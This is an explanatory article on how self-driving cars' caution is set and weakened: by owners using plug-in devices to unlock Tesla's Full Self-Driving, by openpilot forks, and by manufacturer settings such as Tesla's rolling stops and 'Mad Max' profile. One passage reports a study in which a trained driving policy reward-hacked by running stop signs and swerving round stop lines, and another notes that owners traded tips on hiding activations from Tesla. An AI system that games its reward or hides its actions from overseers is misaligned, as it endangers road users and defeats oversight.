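# Aggressive and rule-bending self-driving cars: tampering, competitive pressure and road safety

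## How a self-driving car's behaviour is set and who can change it

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. The main public argument for such cars is that they will reduce crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator of vehicle safety, lists safety among automation's biggest potential benefits, because higher levels of automation remove the human driver from the chain of events that can lead to a crash. This argument assumes that the software drives carefully, keeping to the speed limit, leaving room and giving way. But the software also determines whether a car with the same cameras and brakes stays two seconds behind the vehicle ahead or only one. An attacker, an owner or the manufacturer may be able to change that software after the car leaves the factory.

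### Who counts as the driver

People call two different kinds of product "self-driving". Supervised driver assistance steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human must watch and is still legally the driver. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is the best-known example. An automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions, with no human supervising. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses one in its fleet.

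Engineers and legislators place both products on a 0-to-5 scale maintained by SAE International, an engineering standards body. *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a one-page chart of the scale, puts the main division between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the person in the driver's seat is driving, even with both feet off the pedals, while from Level 3 upwards that person is not driving when the system is engaged.

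| Level | What the system does | Who drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings and momentary help, such as emergency braking | Human |
| 1 | Controls steering or speed | Human |
| 2 | Controls steering and speed together | Human, who must watch throughout |
| 3 | Does all the driving in set conditions, with a human ready to take over on request | System, until the handover |
| 4 | Does all the driving within a limited area | System |
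| 5 | Does all the driving on all roads, in all conditions | System |

Level 3 systems are rare. According to *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), a chapter of the International Energy Agency's yearly report on electric cars, legal responsibility shifts to the manufacturer while a Level 3 system is active. Mercedes-Benz offered the first Level 3 system in 2021, for dense motorway traffic in good weather, and dropped it in early 2026 in favour of a Level 2 system that works in more places. Private buyers therefore mostly get supervised cars, and driverless cars mostly run in company fleets.

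The car's level of automation determines who answers for a traffic offence. Tesla tells owners in its manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, "You are driving Model S at all times." If the software runs a stop sign, the offence is the owner's. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025), by contrast, an engaged automated driving system is the operator for the purposes of traffic law, but the citation goes to the vehicle's owner or, for a commercial driverless service, to the company that holds the state's authorization. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's table of state laws, *Highly automated vehicles* (2026), more than twenty US states let Level 4 and 5 cars run without a licensed driver. New York and Massachusetts still require one in the vehicle.

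Under the Alabama Legislature's *Ala. Code § 32-9C-7* (2024), the automated driving system counts as the operator only while someone operates and maintains it as the manufacturer intended. This condition matters for tampering, which means changing a vehicle's software, hardware or data without the manufacturer's or regulator's permission, because an owner who alters the software could lose the protection of having the system count as the operator.

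The law distinguishes supervised from driverless cars more clearly than drivers do. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman warns that manufacturers can have a strong incentive to blur this distinction, and that drivers who overestimate their car may stop paying the attention its safety depends on.

### Where caution enters

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. A localisation module works out the car's position on a map. Perception detects and classifies the objects around the car, and prediction forecasts how each will move over the next several seconds. Planning then chooses a path and a speed, and control turns these into steering, throttle and brake commands.

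How cautiously a self-driving car drives depends mainly on its driving policy, the planning software that decides what the car does next. Engineers can set some of this caution directly by choosing the following time (the gap to the car ahead divided by speed), the smallest gap the car will accept when it merges or turns across traffic, and its speed relative to the limit. Many driving policies also compare possible manoeuvres by adding up penalties for delay, discomfort and risk, and choose the one with the lowest total.

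Suppose, to simplify, that a car at a junction can either pull out now, with a one in 100,000 chance of a collision, or wait six seconds for a gap with no risk. Pulling out has the lower total penalty if the penalty for a collision is less than the penalty for 600,000 seconds of delay, about a week. An engineer who lowers the collision penalty or raises the delay penalty makes the car pull out more often. Changing the car's predictions can have the same effect, because predicting that the oncoming driver will brake lowers the estimated risk of pulling out.

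Shortening a car's following time, for example, leaves it less time to react when the car ahead brakes. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a following time of 2 s puts them 20 × 2 = 40 m apart, and 1 s puts them 20 m apart. If the leading car brakes hard and both cars brake equally well, they need the same distance to stop, so the follower must start braking before it has covered the original gap. Its time to react therefore equals the following time, 2 s or 1 s.

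If the following car has weaker brakes than the car ahead, halving the gap cuts the time available to react by more than half. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the leader brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower at 6 m/s². The leader stops in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m and the follower in 20²/(2 × 6) ≈ 33.3 m, so the follower needs 8.3 m of the gap for its longer braking distance. A 40 m gap then leaves (40 − 8.3)/20 ≈ 1.6 s to react, and a 20 m gap leaves (20 − 8.3)/20 ≈ 0.6 s. If the follower takes one second to begin braking, it stops almost 12 m behind the leader from the longer gap, but from the shorter one it hits the stationary leader at 10 m/s (36 km/h). The direct gain from the shorter gap is one second of travel time. Formal safe-distance rules, such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, calculate a minimum gap from the cars' speeds, reaction time and braking rates.

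### Hand-set planners and learned ones

An engineer can look up and change the following time in a hand-set planner, but learned planners often contain no such number. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's version 12, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with a single neural network. Such systems are called end-to-end because developers train the whole chain together, from camera image to driving command. They can still have internal parts, which the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes as learned components that developers couple around the final driving behaviour.

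In an older edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the driver could use a scroll wheel to set the percentage by which the car might exceed the speed limit. According to later release notes, in a third-party copy published by Tessie as *Version 2025.32.8.20*, the driver instead used the wheel to select a named speed profile, and a more assertive profile had a higher maximum speed.

Training usually has two stages. First, the model imitates recorded human driving and picks up those drivers' habits. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that different drivers accelerate, brake and interact differently in the same scene, and that a model trained on all of them together offers little control over style. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises, largely in simulation, and a numerical reward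 scores the results. The weights in that reward then determine much of the behaviour that hand-set numbers used to determine.

Changing the weights can make a car drive quite differently. *Distill to Think, Foresee to Act* (2026) cut the weight on progress from 0.4 to 0.1 and raised the weight on comfort from 0.2 to 1.0, and the car tended to keep longer following distances and manoeuvre more gently. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives a cruder example from a racing simulator. The default reward weighted overtaking and collisions at 0.5 each. A reward fitted to a preference for aggressive driving had an overtaking weight of 2.7 and almost no collision penalty, while one fitted to a preference for timid driving had a collision penalty of 2.4.

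*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) gives its reward function in full, so the trade-off between making progress and avoiding crashes is easy to calculate. The researchers trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, by letting copies of one policy drive among each other. A car earned 0.25 points for each waypoint on its route, and the waypoints were about five seconds apart. It lost C × (1 + 0.1v) points for hitting another vehicle, where v is speed in m/s and C is a number between 0 and 1 drawn at random for each car. At 20 m/s, a car with C = 1 lost 3 points in a crash, as much as it earned from twelve waypoints, or about a minute of driving. A car with C = 0.1 lost 0.3 points, which it could earn in about six seconds. The researchers wanted this variety, and the training produced some cars that avoided collisions above all else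 and others that largely ignored them.

The same experiment also produced unintended rule-breaking. Sisask and colleagues gave no penalty for crossing a stop line, because their map did not distinguish stop signs from the much more common give-way signs. In a test simulator, the policy then ran stop signs even with every penalty at its maximum. Of 117 stop-sign violations the researchers watched, 62% involved no other vehicle that the car had to deal with, much as when a human driver rolls through an empty junction, and 14% created a dangerous situation. Most of the 110 red-light violations they examined came from a mismatch between the training and test rules, but in about 16% the car swung into the oncoming lane and passed round the end of the stop line, where crossing carried no penalty. Researchers call it reward hacking when a learned policy collects its reward in a way the designers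 did not intend. A manufacturer can therefore produce a rule-bending car, one that breaks traffic rules in ways many human drivers do, by leaving something out of the reward.

Researchers are putting adjustable controls back into learned planners. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a network scores each possible speed against several safety criteria, and a simple rule picks among the speeds that pass them all. The rule can pick the fastest for efficient driving or the median for a defensive style, and switching between them requires no retraining. Zheng and colleagues built a control that runs from 0 to 1 for each of six styles. They measured harshness by peak acceleration, braking and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), on a scale where the human reference is zero. Their base model scored 0.47, and the harshest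 style at full strength scored 3.24. The harshest style also had a better overall benchmark score, which combines safety, progress and comfort, at 0.941 compared with 0.912 for the base model.

### Updates and recalls

An over-the-air update is new software that a manufacturer sends to cars by radio, often to a whole fleet within days. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a cycle for learned policies in which cars on the road record unusual situations, the company retrains the model on them, and the fleet receives the new policy. An update installed while a car is parked overnight can therefore change its driving style years after its sale.

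US federal oversight mostly happens after a problem has appeared. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA does not approve each new driving policy in advance. Its main instrument is the recall, in which a manufacturer formally reports a safety defect and must notify owners and provide a remedy, which can be just a software update. A manufacturer can release an update that makes its cars more aggressive without filing a recall. It must file one once it or NHTSA finds that the update has created a safety defect, so the recall record mostly covers changes that have already gone wrong.

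### Three routes to worse behaviour

An outside attacker might want money, disruption or physical harm. Breaking into one car's electronics affects only that car, but an attacker who took over a manufacturer's update service could in principle affect every car that accepts its software. To guard against this, manufacturers digitally sign their software so that cars can reject software from any other source. NHTSA calls cybersecurity a critical issue for self-driving technology.

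Owners have unlimited physical access to their cars, which most attackers lack. Their motives are also more ordinary, such as saving time, looking away from the road, or using a function that the manufacturer has blocked in their country. Each owner can alter only one car, but a ready-made device or program can spread the same alteration to many. The problem seems to be real, since Tesla forbids devices that defeat its monitoring of driver attention, and an owner who uses one can permanently lose the driving software.

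The manufacturer can change how its cars drive without breaking into them, because it writes the driving policy, signs the updates and can send them to the whole fleet. Competition gives it a motive to do so. The IEA reports that carmakers see driving automation as one of the main ways to stand out from rivals and earn new revenue. Cautious driving can reduce that revenue, since a robotaxi company earns its money from completed trips. In the simulations of *CounterPlay* (2026), training that drew only on a cautious style led to fewer at-fault collisions than training that drew only on an aggressive one, but also to fewer completed trips.

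A manufacturer may also move from assertive to aggressive driving in steps that each look reasonable. Assertive driving means taking smaller gaps and yielding less often while still aiming to stay lawful and safe. Aggressive driving means gaining time or priority by imposing risk on others, whether or not the car breaks a rule. The same setting can produce either one, depending on its strength, and an outsider who sees only the update notes may be unable to tell which the company has shipped.

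### One policy in thousands of cars

Driverless cars are still few. The IEA counted about 8,000 robotaxis in some 20 cities in 2025, more than double the year before, with services concentrated in China and the United States. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives the same figure for those two countries alone. The IEA cites estimates of 700,000 to 3 million robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities for 2035. Growth since the 2025 count has been quick. Waymo, which reports fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, ran about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of that year (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*) and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Supervised driver assistance is far more common. Around half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025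 could control steering and speed together, although most of these systems work mainly on highways and require hands on the wheel.

The number of cars in a fleet understates its effect, because the cars share one driving policy. Suppose 4,000 human drivers each have an independent 1% chance of misjudging the same awkward junction. About 40 will misjudge it, and the total will rarely be far from 40. Now suppose 4,000 cars run the same software, and there is a 1% chance that the software misjudges that kind of junction. The average is still 40, but most likely either none of the cars or all 4,000 will misjudge it. Real fleets fall between these extremes, because no two cars arrive at exactly the same speed or see exactly the same traffic.

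Sharing software also makes faults easier to find and repair. One crash can expose an error that every car has, and one update can fix it in all of them. But an update can also make the cars drive worse. Unlike human drivers, a whole fleet can shorten its following distance on the same night, and if the cut is from 2 s to 1.8 s, a person watching any single car would probably not notice.

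## Tesla owners who switched on blocked self-driving software

In early 2026, Tesla owners in Europe, China, Turkey and South Korea began using small plug-in devices to switch on Full Self-Driving (Supervised) where regulators had not approved it. Tesla remotely disabled the software on cars where it found such a device, and in October South Korean police sent the cases of 80 people to prosecutors. The owners were tampering with their cars, but they seem mostly to have wanted the software Tesla sells elsewhere, rather than a car that drives more aggressively.

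### A feature that many owners had paid for

Tesla builds the same computer into every car and uses a software lock to keep Full Self-Driving off where local regulators haven't approved it, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers*. Tesla sold the option in some of those places anyway. In China it cost 64,000 yuan, although Tesla had not fully released it there, according to 金融界's *特斯拉FSD低价破解生意盯上中国车主* (2026). South Korean owners sued for refunds. The Asia Business Daily's *Government Regulation Is the Issue* reports that the option had been unusable in the country for nine years, and that Tesla refused refunds, arguing that it had never specified when the feature would arrive. A South Korean court has since rejected a suit by owners, according to SlashGear's *80 Tesla Owners Arrested For Allegedly 'Jailbreaking' Full Self-Driving Mode*.

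When Tesla launched the software in South Korea in November 2025, most owners still could not use it. A trade agreement lets US-built cars that meet US safety standards enter the country without Korean certification. The launch therefore covered the US-built Model S and Model X, and the option cost 9,043,000 won (about $6,200), as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving rolls out in Korea as authorities stress driver liability* (2025) reported. Cars from Tesla's Shanghai factory need Korean certification, which they did not have. The Korea Herald's *Tesla self-driving debut in Korea sparks regulatory disadvantage for Hyundai* put Tesla's sales in the country that year at 47,941 cars, of which 145 came from the United States.

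Owners of China-built Teslas who wanted to use the software lawfully had to buy a different car. Kim Pil-su, a professor of automotive engineering at Daelim University, estimated in The Investor's *Only 2.4% of vehicles eligible, as 85 illegal activation attempts recorded* that a US-built Tesla cost roughly 20 million won more than a China-built one and the software another 8 to 9 million, or about $20,000 in total. A cheaper lawful route opened in July 2026, when Tesla extended the software to older US-built Model 3 and Model Y cars, and completed sales of eligible used Teslas on the trading platform Carrot rose by 221%, according to Money Today's *With FSD unlocked, used Teslas become 'precious'* (2026).

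### Tesla's response to the devices

The unlocking devices connect to the network that links the car's electronic control units and, according to Carscoops, trick the car into registering a location where Tesla allows the software to run. They typically cost around €500, according to Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access* (April 2026). BASENOR, a seller of Tesla accessories, put the range at €500 to $2,000 in *Tesla FSD CAN Bus Hack Crackdown* (2026), while Chinese sellers charged between several thousand and 30,000 yuan. Some South Korean owners reportedly paid only about 30,000 won (just over $20), according to IT之家's *80 名特斯拉韩国车主因非法破解激活 FSD 而被移送检方，查扣 21 台设备*. If that last figure is right, the hardware costs very little and high prices are not a lasting barrier.

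The devices spread widely in March. On 31 March South Korea's transport ministry announced that Tesla's Korean subsidiary had found a vulnerability in its vehicle software and reported it as a cybersecurity threat, according to DigitalToday. By 9 April owners in several countries were saying that Tesla had contacted their car remotely, found the device and removed Full Self-Driving, leaving only the basic Autopilot functions.

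Reports differ on how long the punishment would last. Teslarati's *Tesla hits FSD hackers with surprise move* (2026) quotes a message telling owners that a coming software update might restore some functions. Electrek reports that in China, notices in the car told owners they had permanently lost the software, even if they had paid for it. Tesla also warned owners by email that they were fully liable for any accident while using a device, and that it could refuse warranty repairs even if the device had not caused the damage.

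Tesla had a commercial reason to act quickly, because it expected Dutch regulators to approve the software as early as 10 April, which could have opened the way to the rest of Europe. Some European owners therefore risked a permanent ban shortly before they might have had the feature legally. By the autumn, Finland and Denmark were among the countries that had provisionally approved the software, according to Dagens PS's *80 Teslaägare riskerar fängelse*, while a wider European decision was still pending.

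In June, BASENOR reported that unlocked cars had stopped receiving updates to Full Self-Driving. This penalty reduces safety, because a car running an old version keeps the faults that later versions repair. On 28 August, Tesla appeared to relent. BASENOR's *Tesla Reactivating FSD for Users Banned Over CAN Bus Hacks* (2026) says some banned owners were getting the software back, but it relies on a single post on X, and Tesla had made no statement. It is unclear how many owners benefited, or whether Tesla intended it.

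### The South Korean police case

South Korea went further than Tesla and treated unlocking as a crime. The ministry's announcement of 31 March relied on two articles of the Motor Vehicle Management Act. Under Article 29, a car with the software activated without authorisation no longer meets safety standards, so nobody may drive it. Article 35 forbids anyone without permission to change, install, add or delete software that could affect a vehicle's safe operation. An offender faces up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won (about $15,000), which is about the price gap between a China-built and a US-built Tesla.

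On 23 April the ministry said it had asked the police to investigate. The Asia Business Daily reported in *Tesla's Unauthorized Full Self-Driving Activation Prompts Investigation Request* that remote disabling had sharply reduced the number of attempts that month but had not ended them. Tesla Korea gave the ministry counts of unlocking attempts, but the ministry could not easily pursue the owners itself because privacy law kept it from seeing who they were, Newspim reporter 김 explained in *박용갑 의원 "테슬라 FSD 불법 활성화 85건...신원 특정 불가로 단속 한계*. The police planned to get records from the manufacturer, Newspim reporter 최 wrote in *국토부, 테슬라 자율주행 '무단 활성화' 수사 의뢰*.

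The Seoul police announced on 27 October that they had 80 suspects and had seized 21 devices, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police book 80 people for illegally activating Tesla’s Full Self-Driving mode*. Some suspects had bought devices from Europe or China. One, who worked in IT, had built his own from publicly available information. Suspects had also exchanged advice online, including how to avoid leaving a record of the activation in the car.

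English-language reports disagree on whether the police arrested these people. SlashGear wrote "arrested", Mint's *Tesla FSD crackdown* (2026) used both "booked" and "arrested", and Tom's Hardware wrote that the authorities had "identified" them. The confusion probably comes from translation. The Korean wording in 이데일리's *테슬라 'FSD', 인증 없이 켰다…80명 무더기 '적발'* (2026) means roughly "caught and referred", and Korean police use the word for "caught" whether or not they detain the suspect. "Booked" is therefore the best English word. The police named 80 people as suspects and passed their cases on, and none of these reports mentions anyone in custody. A new prosecution service that opened on 2 October will decide whether to charge them, according to 세계일보's *중국산 테슬라에 ‘FSD’ 몰래 켰다…80명 무더기 송치*.

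The offence concerns the state of the car, so it applies even if the owner never drives badly. South Korea classes Full Self-Driving as Level 2, which makes the driver liable for a crash whether or not the software was enabled lawfully.

### How many cars

An unconfirmed figure of 100,000 unlocked cars has circulated since the spring. Teslarati wrote, without giving a source, that over 100,000 owners in China had "reportedly" installed the devices. ThreatCluster's *Tesla Disables Unauthorized FSD Access in Over 100,000 Vehicles*, which relays an article from the car site Autoevolution, instead gives that number for cars worldwide on which Tesla had disabled the software. One writer may have misread another, or both may have picked up the same rumour.

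The South Korean numbers are far smaller and better documented. The ministry had counted 85 attempts to unlock the software by 28 April, when only 4,292 of the country's 180,684 Teslas could use it legally. The other 176,000 or so were blocked, so there was roughly one known attempt for every 2,000 blocked cars. The true rate could be higher, because some owners were trying to avoid detection, or lower, because the ministry could not tell whether one person had made several attempts.

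Reports from October put the share of eligible cars at 20.7% (47,458 of 229,311) rather than 2.4%. Most of the difference probably comes from July's extension to older US-built cars, though Tom's Hardware treats it as a disagreement between sources. Even after the extension, the owners of about 182,000 Teslas could not get the software legally.

### What the devices changed

The 2026 devices changed where Tesla's software would run. No report on them describes a higher top speed, a shorter following distance or any other change to how the software drives. An unlocked car would presumably offer the same Tesla-designed driving profiles as a lawful one, including the more assertive ones.

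Approved software can drive worse in a place its developers did not prepare it for. In November 2026 the owner of an unlocked Model Y L entered it in a driver-assistance contest broadcast by a Chinese media company. A commentary in 21世纪经济报道's *媒体因破解FSD测试被特斯拉发函警告后回应* (2026) says that the car did less well than online clips had suggested, and attributes this to the lack of Chinese training data. The explanation is plausible, but one car in one contest is weak evidence. The Seoul police also said they had confirmed that unlocked software might misread driving conditions or act against the driver's intentions, but the reports of their announcement include no test results.

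The contest also points to limits in Tesla's ability to detect unlocked cars. Seven months after Tesla began disabling cars remotely, an unlocked one still ran well enough to appear in a live broadcast. IT之家's *使用 FSD 破解版进行智驾测试、被特斯拉发函后，第一电动网 CEO 庞义成回应称“不可能撤稿* (2026) reports that Tesla's lawyers wrote to the media company demanding that it delete its coverage and hand over the cars' identification numbers within 48 hours. The company's chief executive refused to withdraw the coverage. The demand for the numbers suggests that Tesla had not identified the car from its own data, although its lawyers may simply have wanted confirmation.

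An older group of products did weaken a safety function. In July 2025 the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily investigated modules that cost as little as 700 yuan. Sellers promised something close to Full Self-Driving, but the modules delivered much less, according to MGR Online's *เปิดโปงธุรกิจลับ “ปลดล็อกระบบขับขี่อัตโนมัติเทสลา” ในจีน เสี่ยงทั้งชีวิต-หมดสิทธิ์รับประกัน*. They silenced the warning to keep hands on the wheel and kept cruise control on through lane changes. One owner said his car's system froze twice within two weeks and the car once would not start. A single model had sold 69,000 units, according to Ferra.ru's *Китайцы стали продавать отключатель системы контроля рук на руле у Tesla* (2025). This is the largest sales figure with an identifiable source for any of these products.

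Electrek argues that silencing these warnings is probably more dangerous than unlocking the software in a new country, which seems right. An attentive driver in an unlocked car can still catch the software's mistakes, but a driver who has stopped watching can't, even where the software is legal. No report describes a 2026 unlocking device that also silenced the warnings, but an owner could have used a separate device for each.

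Tesla's own record on silencing warnings is mixed. Electrek reports that a prominent promoter of the software evidently used a warning-silencing device in videos that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, shared. NHTSA also wrote to Tesla about a hidden configuration from the company, nicknamed "Elon Mode", that reduced or removed the same warnings without a device.

Earlier research had shown that owners could get deeper into a Tesla's systems than these devices do. In 2023, three doctoral students at the Technical University of Berlin and the security researcher Oleg Drokin used a hardware flaw to take full control of the computer that runs the touch screen, navigation and entertainment. Their changes survived restarts and updates, and Tesla had no known way to fix the flaw with software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unpatchable AMD Chip Flaw Unlocks Paid Tesla Feature Upgrades*. The team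 confirmed that it could unlock heated rear seats, a $300 option, but did not confirm that it could unlock Full Self-Driving or the $2,000 Acceleration Boost. One of the researchers said that the method did not work for every paid upgrade.

### What openpilot lets owners change

Owners who want to change how their cars drive have had a lawful way to try it for years. The US company comma.ai publishes openpilot, open-source software for supervised driver assistance that runs on a separate unit owners add to cars of many makes. Its licence allows anyone to alter the code and pass it on. Whether an altered car may use public roads depends on each country's vehicle law, and a ban as broad as South Korea's Article 35 might well cover such a car.

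comma.ai's safety documentation holds two things fixed. The driver must always be able to take back control at once, by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path faster than an attentive driver can react. A separate layer of code enforces this. It sits between the driving software and the car, checks each command, and blocks any that exceeds set limits on steering or acceleration. On many supported cars the limits are 2 m/s² for speeding up and 3.5 m/s² for braking. A camera also watches the driver and triggers alerts when attention lapses.

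These limits do not restrict following distance, because the checking layer does not measure the gap to the car ahead. openpilot has offered "relaxed", "standard" and "aggressive" settings, with following times of about 1.75, 1.45 and 1.25 s, or 35, 29 and 25 m at 20 m/s. Someone could write a version that follows at 0.8 s, or 16 m at the same speed, and every command it sends could still pass the checks.

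The cap on openpilot's braking makes the following gap more important. Suppose again that the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s, stopping in 25 m. A car braking at 3.5 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 3.5) ≈ 57 m, so it needs a gap of at least 32 m even if it reacts instantly. The relaxed setting leaves about 3 m to spare, or 0.14 s at 20 m/s, and the gaps in the other two settings are too short. In such an emergency the driver, or the car's own emergency braking, has to brake harder than openpilot is allowed to. The limits protect people from sudden wrong movements by the software, but the driver has to handle other dangers.

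comma.ai accepts modified versions, which programmers call forks, within certain bounds. It tells their developers not to disable or weaken the driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering and acceleration. A fork that alters the safety code may not use the openpilot name and must still pass the full set of safety tests. comma.ai bans forks that break these rules, along with their users, from its servers. This is a milder sanction than Tesla's, because a banned user loses online services while the software on the unit goes on driving the car.

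openpilot thus gives a determined owner more power over driving style than the €500 devices did, and comma.ai has less power to take it away. It also appeals to a different sort of person. Someone who shortens openpilot's following distance has to find or write a version that does so, whereas the buyers of Tesla devices were getting a finished product that its manufacturer had already advertised to them. A cheap plug-in that made any Tesla drive more aggressively would be a closer test of demand for aggressive driving, and there is no evidence that anyone sold one.

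### Why a robotaxi would be different

Most of the motives in the Tesla case disappear when the car is not privately owned. A robotaxi passenger has not paid thousands of dollars for a blocked feature and will be in the vehicle for perhaps twenty minutes. A passenger in a hurry might like the car to drive faster, but would gain little from tampering with it, and the company would have their name and payment details. Mechanics, cleaners and depot staff would have the physical access that owners have now. They are fewer and easier to supervise than owners, although one dishonest employee could have access to many cars.

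An operator can also inspect its cars whenever it likes. Tesla had to look for signs of tampering in cars that belonged to other people, some of whom were trying to hide the tampering. A robotaxi company can use digital signatures and similar integrity checks to confirm that the software on every car matches the version it released before the car leaves the depot. No privacy law prevents the company from identifying its own vehicles.

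Enforcement would be harder if the company itself wanted the change. In 2026 nearly all the enforcement depended on Tesla, which reported the vulnerability to the South Korean ministry, supplied the counts of attempts, switched off the software and was expected to provide the police with records. Tesla had good reason to cooperate, because it had approvals pending in Europe and owners were using a product they had no right to run. If a robotaxi operator made its own fleet more aggressive, it would hold the records itself, and nothing in the cars would register as tampering.

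## Tesla's rolling stops and its "Mad Max" setting

In October 2020 Tesla sent some US customers software that could drive a car through a stop sign without stopping. It withdrew the function in a 2022 recall. In October 2025 it released a driving profile called "Mad Max", and within a day there were reports of cars driving well above the speed limit. Tesla wrote and distributed both, so neither involved tampering. In both cases the owner chose the setting and was legally the driver.

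### The rolling-stop recall

The function worked at all-way stops, which are junctions where every approach has a stop sign. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), its formal filing with NHTSA, lists seven conditions. The owner had to have enabled the function in a profile setting, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph (9 km/h). The software had to detect no relevant moving cars near the junction, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road entering the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition was not met, the car came to a complete stop.

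Rolling stops saved very little time. A car that brakes from 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s) to a standstill and then accelerates back to that speed, both at 2 m/s², takes 1.25 s longer than one that rolls through at a steady 5.6 mph, plus any time it spends stopped.

The risk lay mainly in the conditions that relied on detection. If the software failed to detect a cyclist, the car would keep rolling as if the junction were clear. A car that always stops gives the cyclist time to pass and the driver time to notice, even when the software has detected nothing. The low speed limited the danger, since a driver who took one second to react and then braked hard would stop the car in about 3 m.

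By 2021 the setting had three levels: Chill, Average and Assertive. According to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes*, both Average and Assertive allowed rolling stops, so an owner did not have to choose the most aggressive level for the car to break the law at stop signs.

The recall covered 53,822 US cars. Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the function and decided on the recall on 20 January. An over-the-air update disabled rolling stops from early February, about 15 months after their release. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* says that the company acted "proactively", while Electrek's *Tesla brings back ‘Mad Max’ ‘Full Self-Driving’ mode that ignores speed limits* says that NHTSA forced it to. Tesla described the decision as voluntary in its filing, but the dates suggest that the meetings prompted it.

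Insurance Journal (2022) reported that Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the function and that Elon Musk said "there were no safety issues". The filing nevertheless lists 100% of the cars as defective, because the software was doing what its designers intended. A deliberate choice to break a traffic rule could therefore count as a safety defect even if no one had been hurt and a human was supervising.

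Tesla could remove rolling stops cleanly because they were a separate function with written conditions. If its later software, which learned to drive from data, made a rolling stop, engineers would have to retrain it or add an overriding rule, and a regulator would have no list of conditions to read.

### Five speed profiles

Tesla first used the name "Mad Max" in 2018, for a setting in Autopilot, its older and simpler driver-assistance system. Musk presented it as a more aggressive way to change lanes in difficult traffic, such as in Los Angeles. The 2025 version is one of five profiles for Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Tesla describes them in its manual as follows.

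| Profile | Tesla's description |
|---|---|
| Sloth | Drives under the speed limit |
| Chill | Uses slower lanes and makes few lane changes |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lanes more often |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry, with still more lane changes |

Only the entry for Sloth mentions the speed limit. For the others, the software considers the posted limit along with navigation data, the speed of surrounding traffic and records from other Teslas. Those records could push speeds up over time if they include cars that were already speeding, although Tesla does not explain how it uses them.

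The default profile is now Sloth, but an earlier edition of the manual listed Standard. Owners have to select Mad Max, and the car then keeps that setting for later drives. Tesla also varies the profiles by country. When The Driven tried the new software in Australia in June 2026, it found the other four profiles but not Mad Max.

Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the "Mad Max" profile was for "when you’re late to your flight, or to pick your kid from school", according to Notebookcheck. *US agency acts over reports of Tesla ‘Mad Max’ driver assistance mode* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that the company also reposted a user's description of a car weaving through traffic "at an incredible pace".

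### What early users reported

Electrek reported that within 24 hours, cars in Mad Max mode had rolled through stop signs and driven more than 15 mph over the limit, but Notebookcheck wrote that the profile stopped fully at every stop sign. Both reports could be right about different cars or junctions, since a learned policy may not behave the same way each time.

One driver posted a video of a car doing 82 mph past a 65 mph sign, according to Zipper (2025), in *How Tesla’s ‘Mad Max mode’ raises concerns for self-driving car safety*. Another owner said during a live audio discussion that the car was doing 65 mph in a 35 mph zone while its screen highlighted the limit. EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025) relays that account from Rolling Stone. If the owner described it accurately, the software had read the sign and exceeded the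 limit anyway. The EVXL article gives the Mad Max profile's top highway speed as 85 mph.

Other early users liked Mad Max. Teslarati collected comments calling the setting smooth, confident and well suited to heavy, aggressive traffic, though one tester added that it sped up a lot on open roads. A Teslarati writer who had used it about ten times said it passed other drivers on the right and that his car was the fastest on the interstate until he reached Maryland, where it blended in with traffic.

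Many of these people were enthusiasts with early access, and they posted what they found striking. Their videos show that the profile could drive far above the speed limit, but not how often it did.

### NHTSA's questions and investigation PE25012

On 24 October 2025 Shepardson reported that NHTSA had contacted Tesla for more information about Mad Max. The agency announced only this request, though some headlines called it an investigation. It also said that the person at the wheel is fully responsible for driving and for obeying traffic law.

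NHTSA opened a formal investigation, PE25012, on 7 October, before Mad Max came out. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) estimates that the investigation covers 2,882,566 cars, every Tesla equipped with the software. The agency began with 58 incidents, which involved 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths.

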